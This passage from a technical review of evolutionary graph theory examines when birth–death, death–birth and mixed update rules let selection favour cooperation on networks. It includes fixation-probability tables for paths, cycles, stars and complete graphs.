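- A cooperator that starts at node 3 soon has two cooperating followers. It then fails with probability of about η/(Fp), because a defector from the pair has to reach node 3 before a cooperator takes over the pair. Selection changes the chance of success by δη(b − 3c).
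- A cooperator that starts in the pair must first take it over and then place an offspring at node 3 before node 3's offspring retake the pair. This has probability of about ηFp/(1 − p), which selection changes by −2δηc. The benefit to a cooperating pair cancels against the benefit that the first cooperator gave to its partner.

The pair contains two possible starting nodes, so the total is δη(b − 3c − 4c) = δη(b − 7c), and the threshold approaches 7. The cooperators' advantage is proportional to η, so it shrinks as the threshold approaches 7. Chowdhury proves that no weighting of the path has a threshold of 7 or less. A threshold exists only if the two inner weights differ by a factor of more than about 4.54.

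### Where new mutants appear

These results assume that the first mutant appears at a uniformly chosen node. If mutations happen during reproduction, the mutant appears where the offspring lands, which is node i with probability T_i/N. With averaged payoffs, this probability holds at any selection strength, because everyone in a single-type population has the same fitness.

Offspring rarely land on protected nodes. On the six-node path with q = 100 and Q = 1,000,000, about one newborn mutant in 300 appears at a protected node, compared with one in three under uniform placement. The average neutral fixation probability falls from 0.167 to 0.0017. In the limit of widely separated weights, selection still raises a cooperator's fixation probability by the same proportion, δ(b − c)/2, under both placement rules.

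The threshold can still approach 1, but the outer weights must be larger. Under uniform placement, Q only has to be much larger than q. Under newborn placement it has to be much larger than q², because otherwise the many mutants that start at followers outweigh the few that start at protected nodes. If λ = q²/Q stays fixed while q grows, the threshold approaches

(3 + 44λ)/(3 − 6λ)

for λ below 1/2. At λ = 0.1 this is 3.1. If λ is 1/2 or more, sufficiently large values of q rule out cooperation at any benefit-to-cost ratio. Under uniform placement, the threshold approaches 1 in all these cases.

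On the five-node path, newborn placement rules out cooperation. The partners in the pair keep replacing each other, so many mutants appear there, where the benefit doesn't help them. Few appear at the protected node. The next table gives the lowest threshold that different networks can approach.

| Network | Uniform placement | Newborn placement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three nodes | none | none |
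| Four nodes, with a four-cycle | 3 | 3 |
| Four nodes, without a four-cycle | none | none |
| Five nodes, with a five-cycle | 3/2 or lower | 3/2 or lower |
| Five nodes, longest cycle has four nodes | 2 | 2 |
| Five nodes, a path through all of them but no four- or five-cycle | 7 | none |
| Five nodes, no path through all of them | none | none |
| Six or more nodes, with a path through all of them | 1 | 1 |

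Eight of the 21 connected networks with five nodes contain a five-cycle. Chowdhury proves that the lowest possible threshold is 3/2 for four of them. For the other four, which have the most edges, Chowdhury conjectures the same value but proves only that the lowest threshold lies between 1 and 3/2. The conjecture would follow for all four from one inequality on the complete graph. Chowdhury found no violation of this inequality in exact checks of 200 sets of weights or in numerical searches from 3,000 starting points.

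### How extreme the weights must be

The lowest thresholds are limits that no actual set of weights reaches. Chowdhury gives exact thresholds for several examples.

| Network | Edge weights in order | Threshold, uniform placement | Threshold, newborn placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-node path | 1,000; 10; 1; 10; 1,000 | 2.32 | 11.49 |
| Six-node path | 1,000,000; 100; 1; 100; 1,000,000 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
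| Four-cycle | 1; 40; 64,000; 40 | 3.68 | 6.28 |
| Five-cycle | 1; 64; 8,388,608; 8,388,608; 64 | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| Five-node path | 6,400; 1; 80; 40,960,000 | 7.80 | none |

The weights in these examples differ by factors of a thousand to 41 million. Less extreme weights can still favour cooperation, but at higher thresholds. On the four-cycle with weights 1, 10, 1,000 and 10, solving the pair equations gives a threshold of about 10.5 under uniform placement. But Chowdhury proves that on the complete graph with five nodes, weak selection never favours cooperation if the largest weight is at most 1.75 times the smallest.

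The required pattern may be harder to find in nature than the large ratios. The protected node must have almost all its contact with a follower, while the follower has almost no contact with that node relative to its other contacts. The same weights must govern both the game and the placement of offspring. The result also depends on averaging payoffs, since with accumulated payoffs and uniform placement the benefit works against cooperators in all five examples.

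### How long fixation takes

Protection also slows fixation. On the six-node path, the two protected nodes together account for a third of all reproduction while the groups compete, and only about one in q of their offspring crosses the middle edge, so the competition lasts about 3q steps. Two thirds of mutants start at followers and disappear quickly, so the average time until one type has taken over the population is only about q steps.

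For q = 100, a successful mutant takes about 300 steps to reach fixation, compared with 25 steps for a neutral mutant on a complete graph of six nodes. Fixation takes longer when the threshold is lower. With Q = q³, a threshold of 1.01 requires a q of about 600, and a successful mutant then takes about 1,800 steps to fix. On longer paths, fixation takes about Nq/2 steps.

When mutations keep occurring, comparing ρ_C with ρ_D predicts which type is more common in the long run only if one invasion usually ends before the next begins. Because contests are long, this requires mutations to be much rarer than one in q steps. If mutations are this rare and mutants appear at random nodes, the population consists entirely of cooperators for a fraction F/(F + 1) of the time, which is 55% in the example with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.1.

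### Stronger selection

For the six-node path, the result doesn't depend on weak selection. Once the groups have formed, all members of a group have nearly the same payoff, so cooperators have the advantage for any b greater than c. At every fixed selection strength that keeps fitness positive, the threshold approaches 1 as the weights separate. However, for any particular set of weights, the groups describe the outcome well only if selection is not too strong, because a large δb can make rare events matter, such as a follower replacing its protected node.

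Smaller networks are more sensitive. On the five-cycle, selection also acts on the three nodes between the protected ones. A larger benefit raises the fitness of the protected cooperator, but it also raises the fitness of the defector next to the cooperators on the chain, whose offspring can then replace them. With linear fitness, the limiting threshold rises from 3/2 under weak selection to 7/3 at δc = 0.5, and from δc = 0.8 upwards no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. With exponential fitness, a threshold always exists and rises towards 4 as selection becomes stronger.

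On the five-node path, a larger benefit helps a cooperating group but also strengthens the defecting partner that a new cooperator has to beat. In the limit of widely separated weights with exponential fitness, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation unless 2η is less than exp(−2δc). At δc = 1, offspring from node 3 must therefore reach the pair at least about 15 times as often as offspring from the pair reach node 3.

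Svoboda and Chatterjee (2025), in *Promoters of cooperation in evolutionary games*, also constructed networks that promote cooperation over a range of selection strengths. As Chowdhury notes, they used death–birth updating and accumulated payoffs, and their networks have to grow. The six-node path promotes cooperation over such a range under birth–death updating with a fixed number of nodes, but the ratios between its weights have to grow.

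## What changes when death comes first or selection acts on death?

Birth–death updating favours cooperation only on networks with special weights, while death–birth updating favours it on many ordinary ones. The two rules differ in the order of events and in where fitness matters. Fitness affects which member of the whole population reproduces under birth–death updating, but which of a few neighbours reproduces under death–birth updating. Two other rules, in which fitness affects who dies, let us separate these differences.

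### Four rules on a small network

The table gives the probability that i's type replaces the type of its neighbour j in one step. Allen and colleagues list the same four probabilities for isothermal networks.

| Rule | Draw from the whole population | Draw among neighbours | Replacement probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth–death | Parent, by fitness | Who dies, regardless of fitness | p_ij F_i / Σ_k F_k |
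| BD-D | Parent, at random | Who dies, by inverse fitness | (1/N) × (w_ij/F_j) / Σ_k (w_ik/F_k) |
| Death–birth | Who dies, at random | Parent, by fitness | (1/N) × w_ij F_i / Σ_k w_kj F_k |
| Biased voter model (DB-D) | Who dies, by inverse fitness | Parent, regardless of fitness | p_ji (1/F_j) / Σ_k (1/F_k) |

Without selection, both rules that start with a birth are the invasion process, and both rules that start with a death are the voter model.

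The three-node path shows the effect of each choice. The game is again the donation game with b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.1 and linear fitness. Solving the equations for all mixed configurations under each rule gives these fixation probabilities:

| Rule | Cooperator starts at an end | Cooperator starts in the middle | ρ_C | ρ_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth–death | 0.311 | 0.131 | 0.251 | 0.424 |
| BD-D | 0.381 | 0.194 | 0.319 | 0.347 |
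| Death–birth | 0.238 | 0.493 | 0.323 | 0.343 |
| Biased voter model | 0.195 | 0.402 | 0.264 | 0.405 |

The order of events decides which starting position is better. At neutrality, a mutant that starts in the middle fixes with probability 0.2 if birth comes first and 0.5 if death does. But how strongly selection works against cooperators depends mostly on whether fitness affects the first event or the second. The gap between ρ_D and ρ_C is 0.17 under birth–death updating and 0.14 in the biased voter model, where fitness affects the first event, compared with 0.02 and 0.03 under the two rules where it affects the second and neighbours compete.

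### Why the biased voter model is not death–birth updating

The voter model and the death–birth rule both start with a death, and some authors treat them as the same. Kaveh and colleagues use "voter models" as another name for death–birth models, and *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also equates death–birth updating with the voter process. The two are equivalent only at neutrality. Masuda keeps them apart because fitness determines who dies in the voter model of Antal and colleagues, but who fills the vacancy in the death–birth rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues. Nakamaru, Matsuda and Iwasa studied the rule with selection on death in 1997 as the "score-dependent viability model". In 1998, Nakamaru, Nogami and Iwasa studied the "score-dependent fertility model", in which fitness determines who fills the vacancy.

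The biased voter model and death–birth updating give a single mutant with fixed fitness r on a cycle different odds of spreading. In the biased voter model, the mutant dies with weight 1/r. Each of its two neighbours dies with weight 1 and is replaced by a copy of the mutant half the time. The mutant is therefore r times as likely to spread as to die, as in the Moran process. Under death–birth updating, the mutant and its two neighbours are equally likely to die. The mutant fills a neighbour's vacancy with probability r/(r + 1), so it is only 2r/(r + 1) times as likely to spread as to die. With r = 4, the ratio is 4 in the voter model and 1.6 under death–birth updating.

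The second ratio stays below 2 however fit the mutant is, because fitness doesn't protect an individual from death. This limits the fixation probability on every network. If r is extremely large, a mutant with k neighbours fills the first vacancy that opens next to it, so it is lost only if it dies before any of its neighbours does. Once it has an offspring on a neighbouring node, each of the two can replace the other. Its fixation probability is therefore at most k/(k + 1), which is 2/3 on a cycle and (N − 1)/N on a complete graph. In the biased voter model, the fixation probability approaches 1 as r grows.

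### Global and local competition

For games on isothermal networks, the order of events turns out not to matter under weak selection. Consider how selection changes the expected number of copies of individual i after one step. Under death–birth updating, i fills a vacancy at j with probability

(p_ij/N) × [1 + δ(u_i − the average payoff of j's neighbours)].

Under death–birth updating, i gains if its payoff is higher than the average among its neighbours' neighbours, who are two steps away. Under birth–death updating, i gains when its own offspring spread and loses when its neighbours' offspring replace it, so its payoff is compared with those of individuals one step away.

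The same two comparisons appear when fitness affects deaths. In the biased voter model, a neighbour with a high payoff seldom dies and leaves a vacancy for i's offspring, so i again competes with its immediate neighbours. Under BD-D, i competes to survive against the other neighbours of the same parent, which are two steps from i. Competition is therefore between immediate neighbours when selection acts on the first event and between individuals two steps apart when it acts on the second.

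Allen and colleagues turn this into conditions with the same meeting times as before, which average N − 1 steps for the two ends of a one-step walk and N − 2 for a two-step walk. For a three-step walk, the average is N + N/κ̃ − 3, where κ̃ is a property of the network called its effective degree. Weak selection favours cooperation if

- birth–death and biased voter model: −(N − 1)c − b > 0
- death–birth and BD-D: (N/κ̃ − 2)b > (N − 2)c.

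The first condition is the one for a well-mixed population, and no positive b and c satisfy it. The second reduces to b/c > κ̃ on a large network.

The effective degree is a harmonic average of the nodes' Simpson degrees, weighted by how long two lines that leave a node take to meet again. If node i picks a neighbour at random twice, in proportion to the weights, it picks the same one both times with probability Σ_j p_ij². The node's Simpson degree is the inverse of this probability. It equals the number of neighbours when the weights are equal and is smaller when they are unequal. On an unweighted regular network of degree k, the effective degree is k, which gives the threshold from pair approximation.

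Harmonic averages depend mostly on the smallest values, so a few hubs need not prevent cooperation. On a 30-node network grown by preferential attachment, with weights that make it isothermal, individuals have 5.6 neighbours on average but the effective degree is about 2.47. Another network consists of a cycle and a complete graph of equal size, joined by very weak edges. With 50 nodes in each part, the effective degree is 3.84 and the threshold for b/c is 4.08. As the two parts grow, the average Simpson degree grows without limit, while the effective degree approaches 4. If κ̃ is at least N/2, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation, and selection can instead favour paying a cost to harm others.

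The range of competition also determines which benefits affect selection. Allen and colleagues model microbes that release a useful substance, which diffuses along the edges. Under the one-step rules on a large network, selection favours production only if the producer gets back more than the cost. Under the two-step rules, the benefit to a neighbour counts as well. Benefits that reach further also reach competitors, so they cancel out.

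These equivalences hold only on isothermal networks. On the three-node path, birth–death updating and the biased voter model give different values for both ρ_C and ρ_D, because the invasion process and the voter model differ there even without selection.

### Fixed fitness on complete graphs and stars

The range of competition matters for mutants with fixed fitness too. On a complete graph, Masuda finds that birth–death updating and the biased voter model have the fixation probability of the Moran process, (1 − 1/r)/(1 − r^−N). The other two rules have

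- death–birth: [(N − 1)/N] × (1 − 1/r)/(1 − r^−(N−1))
- BD-D: 1/[1 + (N − 1) Σ_m r^(1−m)/(m + r(N − 1 − m))],

where m runs from 1 to N − 1. Both approach the Moran value as N grows. On a small complete graph, leaving one individual out of the competition makes a noticeable difference.

For a star, the biased voter model has the same formula as birth–death updating, [1 − (N − 1)q/N − 1/(N r² q)]/[1 − q^(N−2)/r²], but with

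q = [r(N − 1) + 1]/[r(r + N − 1)].

Under death–birth updating, the fixation probability on a star is

(rN + N + 2r − 2)(rN − r + 1)/[N²(N + 2r − 2)(r + 1)].

Under BD-D it is [(N − 1)A + 1/N]/(1 + B), where

- A = [1 + r(N − 2)]/[2 + r(N − 2)]
- B = [1 + r(N − 1)]/(r − 1) × [1 − N r^(2−N)/(N − 1 + r)].

The table applies Masuda's formulas to networks of ten nodes with r = 4.

| Rule | Complete graph | Cycle | Star |
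|---|---|---|---|
| Birth–death | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| BD-D | 0.726 | 0.652 | 0.663 |
| Death–birth | 0.675 | 0.545 | 0.259 |
| Biased voter model | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.352 |

On a very large star, a mutant's fixation probability approaches 1 − 1/r² under birth–death updating and 1 − 1/r under BD-D. Under both rules that start with a death, it falls towards zero in proportion to 1/N. When a leaf dies, a copy of the hub replaces it, whatever the hub's fitness. A randomly placed mutant almost always starts at a leaf, and it can spread only by filling a vacancy at the hub. It competes with N − 2 other leaves for that vacancy, so on a large star it usually dies before filling it.

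Masuda surveyed all strongly connected six-node networks at r = 4 under birth–death updating and the other update rules. The corresponding Moran fixation probability is 0.750.

| Rule | Average, all networks | Average, undirected networks |
|---|---|---|
| Birth–death | 0.742 | 0.758 |
| Link dynamics | 0.709 | 0.750 |
| Biased voter model | 0.699 | 0.703 |
| BD-D | 0.586 | 0.649 |
| Death–birth | 0.481 | 0.537 |

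One-way edges lower the average under every rule. No network exceeds the Moran value under the last three rules in the table. Masuda attributes the low values under BD-D and death–birth updating mainly to the smaller number of competitors, since at most N − 1 individuals take part in the selective step. In simulations of larger random and scale-free networks with an average degree of 10, death–birth updating still suppressed selection strongly, but BD-D came much closer to the Moran value.

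### The same network can amplify or suppress selection

Masuda compares every rule with the Moran process, so even the complete graph counts as a suppressor under death–birth updating. *Most Undirected Random Graphs Are Amplifiers of Selection for Birth-Death Dynamics* (Hindersin and Traulsen, 2015) instead compares each network with the complete graph under the same rule. This removes the disadvantage that death–birth updating has in any small population and leaves only the effect of the network.

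They generated random networks of up to 14 nodes by including each possible edge with a fixed probability, then calculated fixation probabilities numerically from the full transition matrix. They called a network an amplifier if it lowered the fixation probability at r = 0.75 and raised it at r = 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, and a suppressor if it did the reverse. Almost all non-isothermal networks were amplifiers under birth–death updating, whereas under death–birth updating almost all networks were suppressors and none were amplifiers.

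Under death–birth updating, the cycle is neither an amplifier nor a suppressor of selection, because it lowers the fixation probability of both beneficial and harmful mutants relative to the complete graph. With four nodes, the fixation probability is 2r²/(3r² + 2r + 3) on the cycle and 3r²/[4(r² + r + 1)] on the complete graph. These are 0.421 and 0.429 at r = 2, and 0.105 and 0.107 at r = 0.5.

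Because the classification uses only a few values of r, Hindersin and Traulsen could have missed networks whose effect changes at higher fitness. Most of the effects are also small. Their result shows that weak amplifiers are common under birth–death updating, while strong ones like the star are unusual.

### Mutants that reproduce faster and mutants that live longer

A mutation can change how often an individual reproduces, how likely it is to die, or both. Kaveh and colleagues give mutants a birth rate r and a death rate d, with both rates equal to 1 for residents. In their version of birth–death updating, birth rates determine who reproduces, and then death rates determine which neighbour dies. In their death–birth rule, death rates determine who dies, and then birth rates determine which neighbour reproduces. The four earlier rules are special cases in which only one rate differs between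 types.

The two orders are linked by a duality. If one exchanges the words "birth" and "death" throughout the birth–death rule, and also exchanges r and d, the result is the death–birth rule with gains and losses of mutants swapped. When the number of mutants m determines these probabilities, as on a complete graph, the ratio γ_m of losses to gains satisfies

γ_m under death–birth with rates (r, d) = 1/γ_m under birth–death with rates (d, r).

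The isothermal theorem covers birth–death updating when mutants differ only in their birth rate. By duality, it also covers death–birth updating when they differ only in their death rate, which is the biased voter model. In other cases it generally fails. On a very large cycle, if r is greater than d, the fixation probabilities are

- birth–death: (1 + d)(r − d)/[r(1 + d) − d(d − 1)]
- death–birth: 2(r − d)/[2r + d(r − 1)].

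The next table compares two mutants that both have r/d = 2. In a large well-mixed population, each takes over with probability 0.5.

| Mutant | Birth–death, large cycle | Death–birth, large cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces twice as fast (r = 2, d = 1) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dies half as often (r = 1, d = 0.5) | 0.43 | 0.50 |

On a complete graph, the difference between the orders disappears as 1/N. Kaveh and colleagues conjecture that, in general, it is of the order of one over the number of neighbours. For faster-reproducing mutants on large lattices with k neighbours per node, they approximate the death–birth probability by

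k(r − 1)/(kr + r − 1).

At r = 2 this gives 0.44 with four neighbours and 0.47 with eight. The formula matched simulations well on a 20 by 20 lattice, but deviated slightly on smaller lattices when fitness was far from neutral.

### Mixing the rules in a game

Real populations don't follow a strict sequence of one birth and one death. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, therefore let each step follow the death–birth rule with probability θ and the birth–death rule otherwise. (They call this probability δ.)

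On a regular network the two rules are the same without selection, so under weak selection their effects simply average. With summed payoffs, a cooperator is behind its competitor by kc under birth–death updating and by kc − b under death–birth updating. The average is kc − θb, and cooperation is favoured if

b/c > k/θ.

Simulations on a square lattice of 100 individuals agreed well with the predictions. Zukewich and colleagues conclude that pure birth–death updating is a special case whose results may not be robust, because any θ above zero gives cooperation a finite threshold.

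That conclusion depends on the population being large. The meeting times that Allen and colleagues derived for isothermal networks also apply to the mixed rule, and give the threshold

b/c > (N − 1 − θ)/(θN/κ̃ − 1 − θ),

provided that the denominator is positive. If it is zero or negative, no benefit is large enough. The table shows the threshold for networks in which everyone has four neighbours.

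| Share of death–birth steps, θ | Very large population | 100 individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.26 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8.95 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 70.6 |
| 0.04 | 100 | none |

In a population of 100, weak selection can favour cooperation only if more than about 4% of steps follow the death–birth rule. Even in a very large population, when only a small share of steps follow that rule, cooperation needs such a high benefit-to-cost ratio that birth–death updating remains a good approximation for ordinary benefits and costs.

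Zukewich and colleagues attribute the difference to competition between relatives. Under death–birth updating, everyone faces the same risk of death, whereas under birth–death updating, cooperators increase their own risk of death by making their neighbours fitter.

For other games under the mixed rule, weak selection favours cooperation in a large population if

k(R + S − T − P) + θ(R − S + T − P) > 0.

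In a social dilemma, a cooperating partner is always better than a defecting one, so R > S and T > P, which makes the second term positive. By this test, a regular network never makes it harder for selection to favour cooperation, even in the Snowdrift game. The test compares fixation probabilities, so it doesn't contradict pair approximation, which predicts that in some Snowdrift games the network lowers the share of cooperators in a long-lasting mixture.

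### Mixing the rules with fixed fitness

On networks with unequal degrees, mixing birth–death and death–birth updating changes even the neutral process. Brewster and colleagues prove that if the two rules are equally likely, a neutral mutant starting at any node of any undirected, unweighted network fixes with probability exactly 1/N. If nodes i and j are neighbors, a birth–death step copies i onto j with probability 1/(N k_i), and a death–birth step does so with probability 1/(N k_j). The average of these two probabilities is the same for copying j onto i, so the expected number of mutants stays constant.

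When birth–death and death–birth updating are mixed, the fixation probability doesn't always lie between those of the two pure rules. On one five-node network with degrees 1, 4, 2, 3 and 2, a neutral mutant that starts at a node of degree 2 takes over with probability 0.194 under birth–death updating and 0.167 under death–birth updating, but 0.2 under an equal mix.

If a network has only two different degrees, d₁ and d₂, Brewster and colleagues find that a neutral mutant's chance from a node of degree d₂, divided by its chance from a node of degree d₁, is

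[(1 − θ)d₁ + θd₂]/[(1 − θ)d₂ + θd₁].

On a star with 100 nodes, the hub's value rises from 0.0001 at θ = 0 to 0.01 at θ = 0.5 and 0.5 at θ = 1. Most of the increase comes near θ = 1, and the value is still only 0.33 at θ = 0.99. Even a small share of birth–death steps lowers the hub's value substantially, because almost all of those steps replace the hub.

Mixing also limits amplification. Josef Tkadlec and colleagues studied the mixed rule in *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating* (2019). As Brewster and colleagues summarize the result, any share of death–birth steps makes amplification transient, meaning that it disappears when the mutant's advantage is large enough. The case of extremely high fitness shows why. The mutant then fails only if it dies before it first spreads, which has probability

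θ/[N(1 − θ) + θ(k + 1)]

from a node with k neighbours. This risk is smallest when k is N − 1, so at high enough fitness the complete graph has a higher fixation probability than any other unweighted network.

In 2024 Jakub Svoboda and colleagues described networks that amplify selection under both pure birth–death and pure death–birth updating for a limited range of r, between 1 and 1.2.

### Deriving the order of events from birth and death rates

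The mixed rule does not specify what determines θ. *Evolutionary graph theory derived from eco-evolutionary dynamics* (Pattni, Overton and Sharkey, 2020) starts from a model in which births and deaths are separate events and population size can vary. The usual update rules are special cases of this model under additional assumptions. In one version, an overcrowded node quickly loses an individual and an empty node quickly receives one, so every node almost always holds one individual.

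The occupant of a node can then change in two ways. In a birth–death step, an offspring is placed on an occupied node, and one of the two occupants dies. In a death–birth step, an individual dies of natural causes, and its neighbours compete for the empty node. In *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory*, Dew and Overton (2025) use this model to vary the natural death rate μ. The model gives birth–death updating at μ = 0 and approaches death–birth updating as μ grows.

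They applied it to stars on which every node also has an edge to itself. Residents had a birth rate of 1, and in the simulations mutants had a birth rate of 3 on networks of 4 to 40 nodes. As the death rate μ increased, the star changed from an amplifier to a suppressor. For large stars and advantageous mutants, Dew and Overton show that this change happens at a death rate of at most about 1/√N. The bound is 0.1 for 100 nodes and 0.01 for 10,000, so even rare natural deaths turn a large star into a suppressor.

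A rough calculation explains the square root. A hub's offspring reaches any particular leaf at a rate of order 1/N, so once μ is well above 1/N, most changes at leaves follow natural deaths. The hub's fitness does not affect these changes, so the star's extra amplification shrinks to order 1/(Nμ). A hub occupant can also fill several vacancies before another individual replaces it, which adds random variation of order μ. The two effects balance when μ is about 1/√N.

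Brewster and colleagues translate the model into a mixed rule in which a fraction θ = μ/(φ + μ) of steps follow the death–birth rule, where φ is the average birth rate. With φ = 1 and μ = 0.1, θ is about 9%. In a game, φ rises as cooperators spread, so θ would fall instead of staying constant.

*Toward a Universal Model for Spatially Structured Populations* (2021) separates migration from both birth and death. In this model too, the star can amplify or suppress selection, depending on how asymmetric migration is between the hub and the leaves. The outcome doesn't depend on a choice of update rule, and experimenters can measure and adjust the asymmetry.

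### Which rule suits which population?

The derivation from birth and death rates suggests choosing between the update rules by whether a birth or a death usually starts a replacement. Birth–death updating fits populations in which newborns push out established neighbours and few individuals die for other reasons, while death–birth updating fits populations in which individuals can establish themselves only where a death has left a place empty.

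Whether fitness should affect births or deaths depends on the trait. Kaveh and colleagues give examples from cancer. Cells that no longer need external growth signals, or that ignore signals to stop growing, have a higher birth rate, while cells that evade programmed cell death have a lower death rate. A drug that kills mutant cells raises their death rate and may leave their birth rate unchanged.

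This choice affects how we interpret data. Vermeulen and colleagues measured how mutant stem cells spread in the intestinal crypts of mice, and fitted the results to a birth–death model on a ring in which mutants differ only in how fast they divide. Kaveh and colleagues point out that any pair of birth and death rates along a curve gives the same fixation probability, and that the curve depends on whether birth or death comes first. The fitted r therefore may not be the mutant's actual division rate.

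In social models, replacement represents a change of strategy. Death–birth updating describes people who reconsider at random times and prefer to copy successful neighbours. The biased voter model better describes people who reconsider because they are dissatisfied and then copy a random neighbour. Birth–death updating describes successful people who spread their strategy to a random neighbour. Of the three, only death–birth updating can support cooperation in the donation game on a regular network with weak selection.

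Estimating θ directly would be useful, but Brewster and colleagues consider this goal speculative. It would require measuring fixation probabilities or times in a population with a known network, and several values of θ might fit the same measurements.

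## Which other modelling choices break the equivalence?

Reversing the order of birth and death replaces the invasion process with the voter model. A model can also keep birth–death updating but change how individuals count their payoffs, whom they play with, how often each node reproduces, or whether everyone always plays the same two-player game. Most of these changes affect only selection, not the neutral process. For these, the calculation with pairs of ancestral lines still works but can give a different result for cooperation.

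### Adding payoffs up

On a regular network, summing payoffs instead of averaging them changes only the selection strength. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, looked for the most general networks on which everyone plays equally often. If every individual starts one game per unit of time with a random neighbour, the individual at node i plays 1 + T_i games on average, one that it starts and T_i that its neighbours start, where T_i is the node's temperature. Everyone therefore plays equally often only on isothermal networks. If degrees are uncorrelated, a node with k neighbours plays about 1 + k/⟨k⟩ games. This estimate agreed well with simulations.

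If individuals play with all their neighbours and add up the payoffs, fitness depends on degree even when everyone has the same strategy. The table shows this for a star with four leaves, where b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.1. Each leaf has only one neighbour, so adding up payoffs doesn't change its fitness.

| Situation | Hub's fitness, averaged payoffs | Hub's fitness, summed payoffs | Fitness of each leaf |
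|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 1.20 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| Only the hub cooperates | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| Only the hub defects | 1.30 | 2.20 | 0.90 |

When everyone cooperates, the descendants of the individual at node i take over the population with probability proportional to F_i/k_i. For the individual at the hub, this probability is 0.059 with averaged payoffs and 0.086 with summed payoffs. With summed payoffs, the process is still the invasion process at δ = 0, but when δ > 0 selection acts on position as well as type, which no fixed r can reproduce.

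Solving the game exactly on this star gives the following fixation probabilities.

| Fixation probability | Neutral | Averaged payoffs | Summed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, random node (ρ_C) | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.072 |
| Defector, random node (ρ_D) | 0.200 | 0.331 | 0.375 |
| Defector starting at the hub | 0.059 | 0.124 | 0.204 |

To use total instead of average payoffs in the weak-selection calculation, multiply each average payoff by the node's total weight s_i and leave the pair equations unchanged. On a star with ten nodes, ρ_C − ρ_D changes from −δ(0.72b + 1.46c) to −δ(0.67b + 7.31c). The cost has five times as much effect because a cooperator at the hub now pays it nine times. Selection also has to be weaker for the approximation to hold, since even the best-connected individual's total payoff must have only a small effect on its fitness.

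Chowdhury proves that with summed payoffs, cooperation can also succeed only if b > c, provided that both types of mutant appear at the same nodes with the same probabilities. These probabilities can differ between the two types if mutants appear at birth. With summed payoffs, well-connected individuals in an all-cooperator population reproduce more often, so selection influences where new defectors appear. On the four-cycle with weights 1, 40, 64,000 and 40, more defectors appear in the strongly linked pair, where they seldom take over. This gives cooperation a threshold of b/c ≈ 1.40. Without this shift in where defectors appear, the benefit would work against cooperators.

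These results seem to conflict with the well-known finding that networks with hubs promote cooperation when payoffs are summed, but that finding comes mostly from models in which individuals imitate their neighbours. Maciejewski and colleagues attribute it to feedback at favourable nodes, where an individual spreads its strategy to its neighbours, which then raises a cooperator's payoff and lowers a defector's. Hubs are favourable under their imitation rule, as in the voter model. Under birth–death updating, neighbours replace a hub's occupant so often that a high payoff there helps its lineage much less.

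Even under imitation, the advantage depends on how individuals count payoffs. Averaging payoffs can remove it, and Masuda found in 2007 that a participation cost for each interaction can too.

### Donations of a fixed total size

In the donation game with summed payoffs, a cooperator with more neighbours gives more in total. Alternatively, a cooperator at j could pay c once and divide a total benefit b among its neighbours, with node i getting the share p_ji. The individual at i then receives b z_i, where

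z_i = Σ_j p_ji x_j.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, compared the two kinds of donation under death–birth updating. If a cooperator makes a separate donation to each neighbour, b/c must exceed the mean degree. If a cooperator's total donation is fixed, b/c must exceed the harmonic mean of the degrees, which is lower unless all degrees are equal. On a network where half the nodes have 4 neighbours and half have 12, the thresholds are 8 and 6.

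Birth–death updating gives a very different result, which follows from the neutral process. Let

Φ = Σ_{i<j} γ_ij x_i x_j,

where γ_ij = w_ij/(s_i s_j) as before, so that Φ measures contact between cooperators. Its expected change in one neutral step is

E[ΔΦ] = −(1/N) Σ_{i<j} γ_ij (z_i − z_j)(x_i − x_j).

The sum on the right is also what the benefit contributes to the drift in ω, the weighted share of cooperators. Over the whole process, the benefit's contribution J is therefore −N times the expected change in Φ. With a single cooperator, Φ starts at zero. It ends at Σ_{i<j} γ_ij if cooperators take over, which has probability 1/N for a random starting node, and at zero otherwise. So

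J = −Σ_{i<j} γ_ij.

This is negative on every undirected network, whatever its weights. Weak selection therefore never favours cooperation with fixed donations, even on the six-node path whose weights can bring the threshold for averaged payoffs close to 1. The benefit may have little effect. On every star J is −1, and with ten nodes ρ_C − ρ_D is about −δ(0.02b + 1.46c). The result holds only for weak selection. Chowdhury cites earlier examples in which cooperation succeeds at intermediate selection strengths under other rules for sharing benefits.

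### Separate networks for playing and replacement

People may interact with some individuals and learn from others, and animals may help neighbours that their offspring never displace. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Evolutionary graph theory*, model this with two regular networks on the same nodes. Each individual has h game partners and g replacement neighbours, with l individuals in both groups.

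Without selection, types spread by the invasion process on the replacement network, so clustering develops only along replacement edges. A partner who is not also a replacement neighbour is no more likely to share a player's type than a random individual is.

For weak selection in a large population, pair approximation gives these conditions for cooperation in the donation game:

| Update rule | Condition for cooperation | h = 8, g = 4, l = 2 | h = 4, g = 8, l = 2 |
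|---|---|---|---|
| Birth–death | never favoured | none | none |
| Death–birth | b/c > hg/l | 16 | 16 |
| Imitation | b/c > h(g + 2)/l | 24 | 20 |

Separating the networks doesn't help cooperation under any of these rules. With death–birth and imitation updating, the threshold is lowest when the two networks are identical, and no threshold exists when they share no edges. Simulations of these two rules agreed better with the theory in larger populations. For h = 8, g = 4 and l = 2, the simulated death–birth threshold was about 22 with 100 individuals and 17 with 500.

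Separate networks do not help cooperation under birth–death updating. A cooperator gives less help to its competitors, but it also gains less from clustering. With an overlap of l, both effects average lb/g, so the benefit still cancels and only the cost remains.

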